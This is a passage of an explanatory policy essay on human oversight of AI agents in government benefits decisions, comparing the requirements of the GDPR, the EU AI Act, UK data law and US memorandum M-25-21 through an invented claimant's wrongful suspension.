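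The work so far has been mostly preparation. The first four agents arrived in May, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). It describes them as mainly helping staff. The customer-service agent, for example, finds information for employees dealing with the public. Aletihad (2026) reported that one strand of the plan aims to convert half of internal operations such as human resources, finance, procurement and audit. Mistakes in those operations would be less likely to cause a resident to lose her income.

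In November the UAE cabinet approved a strategy and a shared technical platform called FedAI, and the government named its first 17 partners. The government wants to train 80,000 employees and at least halve the time its operations take, according to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*. Mira, an AI assistant for the public, is due in March 2027.

The 50% target could mean very different things. Mohamed Roushdy, an information chief at a UAE finance company, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that it was achievable if it included services that AI only assists, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were still constrained. It also matters whether the government counts services or applications. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services and five receive 90% of applications. If the government counts services, the ministry could reach the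 target by converting the 50 least-used ones, which would affect fewer than 6% of applications, while converting the five busiest would affect 90% of applications but count as only 5% of services.

Over the two years, the government will assess ministers and agency heads on how this turns out. The criteria Sheikh Mohammed listed include how quickly they put the new standards into practice and how well they master AI tools. He didn't mention wrongful refusals or successful appeals. Robodebt's managers also had targets, for volume and savings, and reported meeting them throughout 2016 while their own staff warned that the debts were wrong.

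## What the law requires of the human

Michigan's unemployment agency involved a person in many of its mistaken findings of fraud. Whether that kind of involvement satisfies the law depends on what the law requires the person to do. The main rules in the European Union, Britain and the US federal government differ on this, so an arrangement that is lawful in one place may be unlawful in another.

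### EU data protection and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing income support is clearly such an effect. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. Only the last is much use to the invented benefits agency, because Ana has no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent when she needs the money.

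The GDPR doesn't define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A supervisor who watches the day's suspensions on a screen has not considered Ana's data. Ana's suspension would therefore still be solely automated, and the agency would need a law that allowed it.

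In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank then turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would be responsible for a decision it couldn't explain, and SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so.

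If the benefits agency bought its fraud agent from an outside company, the score of 82 might count as a decision for the same reason, even if a person reviewed it afterward. It would be hard to show how strongly the reviewer relied on the score. If reviewers approved 199 of every 200 suspensions, a court would have to know what they looked at to tell whether they were copying the score or checking each file and finding that the agent was nearly always right.

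### What a nominal person is worth

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that rules limited to fully automated decisions encourage organisations to advertise a human in the loop without explaining what that person does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental credentials. They also cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which was meant to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems that way.

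Involving a person can take very little time. A clerk who spent five seconds approving each of the benefits agency's 200 daily suspensions would need less than 17 minutes a day, and the agency could then say that no suspension was solely automated.

The guidance on token gestures and the SCHUFA ruling close much of this loophole on paper, but someone still has to find out that the clerk's review took five seconds, and Ana's letter won't mention it. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a regulator could ask for records of how long each review took and which documents the clerk opened. An agency that had to give those records to anyone who appealed would gain much less from a nominal reviewer.

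Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. Wilson and colleagues overstate one consequence of the loophole when they write that this right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. If a person took part in the decision, Ana could still request her data, but she might lose her right to an explanation of the software's logic.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

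The EU's AI Act starts from the use of the software instead of the absence of a person. It classes some uses as high-risk, including deciding who gets public benefits, and requires human oversight of all of them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design of a high-risk system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
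- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A benefits agency that built its own chain of agents would have both sets of duties. Neither set of duties mentions time, but the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and it would be hard to argue that half a second is enough time to do so.

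Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Supervising AI-to-AI interactions could therefore satisfy it, provided that people do the supervising, with AI monitors only assisting them. The supervisors would also need to be able to open Ana's case and reverse her suspension, since a screen that showed only totals would not let them override the system in a particular situation. The oversight also has to be stronger when the agents work more independently.

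The duty about automation bias is weak because it requires that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, but not that they resist it. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had been trained. An agency could put a warning on every screen and reasonably claim to have met this part of the article, with little effect on what its reviewers catch.

The Act also sets requirements for matters such as data quality, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after those requirements are applied. An agency therefore can't excuse an inaccurate fraud agent by promising that someone will check it.

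### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it.

The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees the first one's answer is more likely to repeat its mistakes, just as two similar AI monitors are more likely to make the same mistakes.

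The two-person requirement has a large exception, though. It doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A government could therefore remove the protection where people need it most, although the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

### Adding a person doesn't lower the risk category

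An agency can't escape the high-risk rules by having an official make the final decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. One of the draft's examples closely resembles the agency's fraud agent. The software in the example flags benefit applications for possible fraud, and a case handler then takes over. It is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

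Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the requirements either. If linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the draft treats them as one system, even if some do only minor tasks. This fits Ana's case well, but her own app, where the first error in the chain occurred, would probably not be covered because a private company runs it for her and not on the agency's behalf.

The draft would also make it easier to use AI to check people than to use AI to check AI. It would exempt some software that looks for unusual patterns in decisions officials have completed, as long as a person properly reviews what it finds. An AI monitor that checks other AI agents' decisions has no completed human assessment to work from, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

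The draft also classes a system that only grants benefits as high-risk, because the agency may later reclaim a mistaken payment. It has no equivalent of the health-coverage rules that let software approve coverage but leave refusals to clinicians.

The draft does let a promise of human review reduce the burden in one case. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports first. A handler with a long queue may read only the summary, and the provider claiming the exemption may never find out.

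### When the duties begin

The oversight duties were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them.

| System | Date of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
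| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A benefits agency that started using its agents on 1 December 2027 could therefore have another two years and eight months to comply. It might not get that long, because developers replace AI models every few months and a new model could count as a significant change. The amendments don't specify whether it does, and an agency could respond by keeping an outdated model in use.

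The same amendments softened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff using AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but needn't guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems is more demanding.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and by late October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only bought itself time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk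 systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could still agree with her about the delay.

McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that companies must appoint an overseer but are not told how to do it or how the requirement will be enforced. She is mostly right about the lack of instructions, but she overstates the problem with enforcement. The Act provides for supervisory authorities and fines, though each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

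### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

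The bigger change is that failing the test no longer generally rules out a significant decision. An organisation may make such decisions by software alone if it tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. The old restriction remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British version of the benefits agency could therefore automate suspensions of ordinary income support much more easily than suspensions of disability payments.

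This gives agencies less reason to add a human reviewer in name only, because full automation is now lawful in more cases. Some incentive remains, because an agency that claims meaningful human involvement doesn't have to offer these safeguards unless another law requires them. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues find that organisations rarely explain how they achieve this.

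The agency could provide all these safeguards and still offer Ana a person only after she had missed the rent.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The White House's budget office set the main rules for American federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to government services. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so adding a reviewer doesn't by itself exempt an agency from the rules. An agency could still argue that a system's score is only one factor among several and not a principal basis for the decision.

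Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who run them. They must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Where appropriate, they must also give people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so an agency that supervised AI-to-AI work instead could comply if it also ran a working appeal process.

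Saini's plan to let agents ask trucking companies for documents probably isn't high-impact, but letting them shut a company down would be. The memorandum also wouldn't have covered Michigan's fraud software, because it binds federal agencies, not states.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place or stop using the systems that lacked them, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. Most of the deployed high-impact uses in Brookings' data lacked some of the required information. Most of those records predate the deadline, so some agencies may have caught up since. But a memorandum is an instruction from one part of government to another, and a claimant generally can't sue an agency for ignoring it.

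### Which arrangements would be lawful?

The table shows how the agency's options would probably fare. The AI Act column assumes that the Act's high-risk duties already apply and that the agency meets its other duties under the Act.

| Arrangement for suspensions | GDPR | AI Act | UK data protection law | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer with the payslip, 48 minutes and real authority decides | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful with testing and appeals |
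| A reviewer sees only "82, suspend" and approves | Probably counts as solely automated | Probably unlawful | Probably counts as solely automated, so safeguards apply | Doubtful |
| Supervisors watch the agents and can reverse any suspension | Needs a law that authorises it | Can be lawful | Lawful with safeguards, except for some uses of sensitive data | Can be lawful with appeals |
| Nobody watches, but claimants can appeal to a person | Needs a law that authorises it | Unlawful | Same as for supervisors | Probably unlawful |

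An EU agency has to meet the requirements in both of the first two columns. It could move its people to supervising AI-to-AI interactions only if parliament had authorised automated suspensions and the supervisors could do everything on Article 14's list. Complying with these rules also wouldn't make a decision lawful if it broke another law, as Robodebt's income averaging did.

### A decider, an appeal or proof

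Lawmakers who want to protect people like Ana can require a human to make the decision, require a human to hear appeals, or require proof that the whole system performs well. The GDPR is closer to the first approach and British law to the second. The AI Act and M-25-21 contain parts of the third but also require human involvement.

Suppose 20 of the agency's 200 daily suspensions are wrong. A reviewer who sees the file might correct 15, and one who sees only the score might correct two. If the agency relies on appeals, perhaps ten of the 20 people appeal and eight win. The last row of the table assumes a rule that no more than 2% of suspensions may be wrong. All these figures are invented.

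| Rule | Wrongful suspensions that remain each day | When the correction comes |
|---|---|---|
| Human decider with the file | 5 | Before payments stop |
| Human decider with only a score | 18 | Before payments stop |
| Human appeal | 12 | After payments stop |
| Proof of performance | 4 or fewer | Before the agency may use the system |

The performance rule does best here partly because the table is calculated as if the agency meets it. Investigators could show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of suspensions are wrong by checking 149 at random and finding no mistakes. But a system with a true error rate of 1% would fail that test more than three times in four. With a sample of 1,000, the agency could pass with up to 12 mistakes, and the same system would pass about four times in five. The agency's 20 reviewers could investigate 1,000 suspensions in a week, a modest requirement before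 letting software stop people's income.

Such a test would have found Ana's problem quickly if holiday pay caused 60 of each day's 200 suspensions. Even a random sample of ten files would have a 97% chance of including at least one of those cases. A rarer fault might barely affect the average, so the law would also have to require separate results for different groups of claimants and types of income, and a new test after each significant change to the agents.

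Somebody also has to define a wrong suspension and choose the 2%. The EU's wait for technical standards suggests that this could take years, whereas a legislature can require a human decider right away. Passing the test would still leave four people a day with wrong suspensions, and they would need an appeal. A claimant who values a hearing for its own sake would want one even if the error rate were zero.

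Each rule can be gamed. An agency that must have a human decider can hire the clerk who spends five seconds on each case. An agency that must offer appeals saves money when people don't use them, unless the law makes it keep paying claimants until the appeal is over. An agency that must prove performance will prefer easy test cases, so someone else should choose them. Green's proposal would also make the agency prove that its reviewers and software work well together, which would expose the clerk as well as a bad fraud agent.
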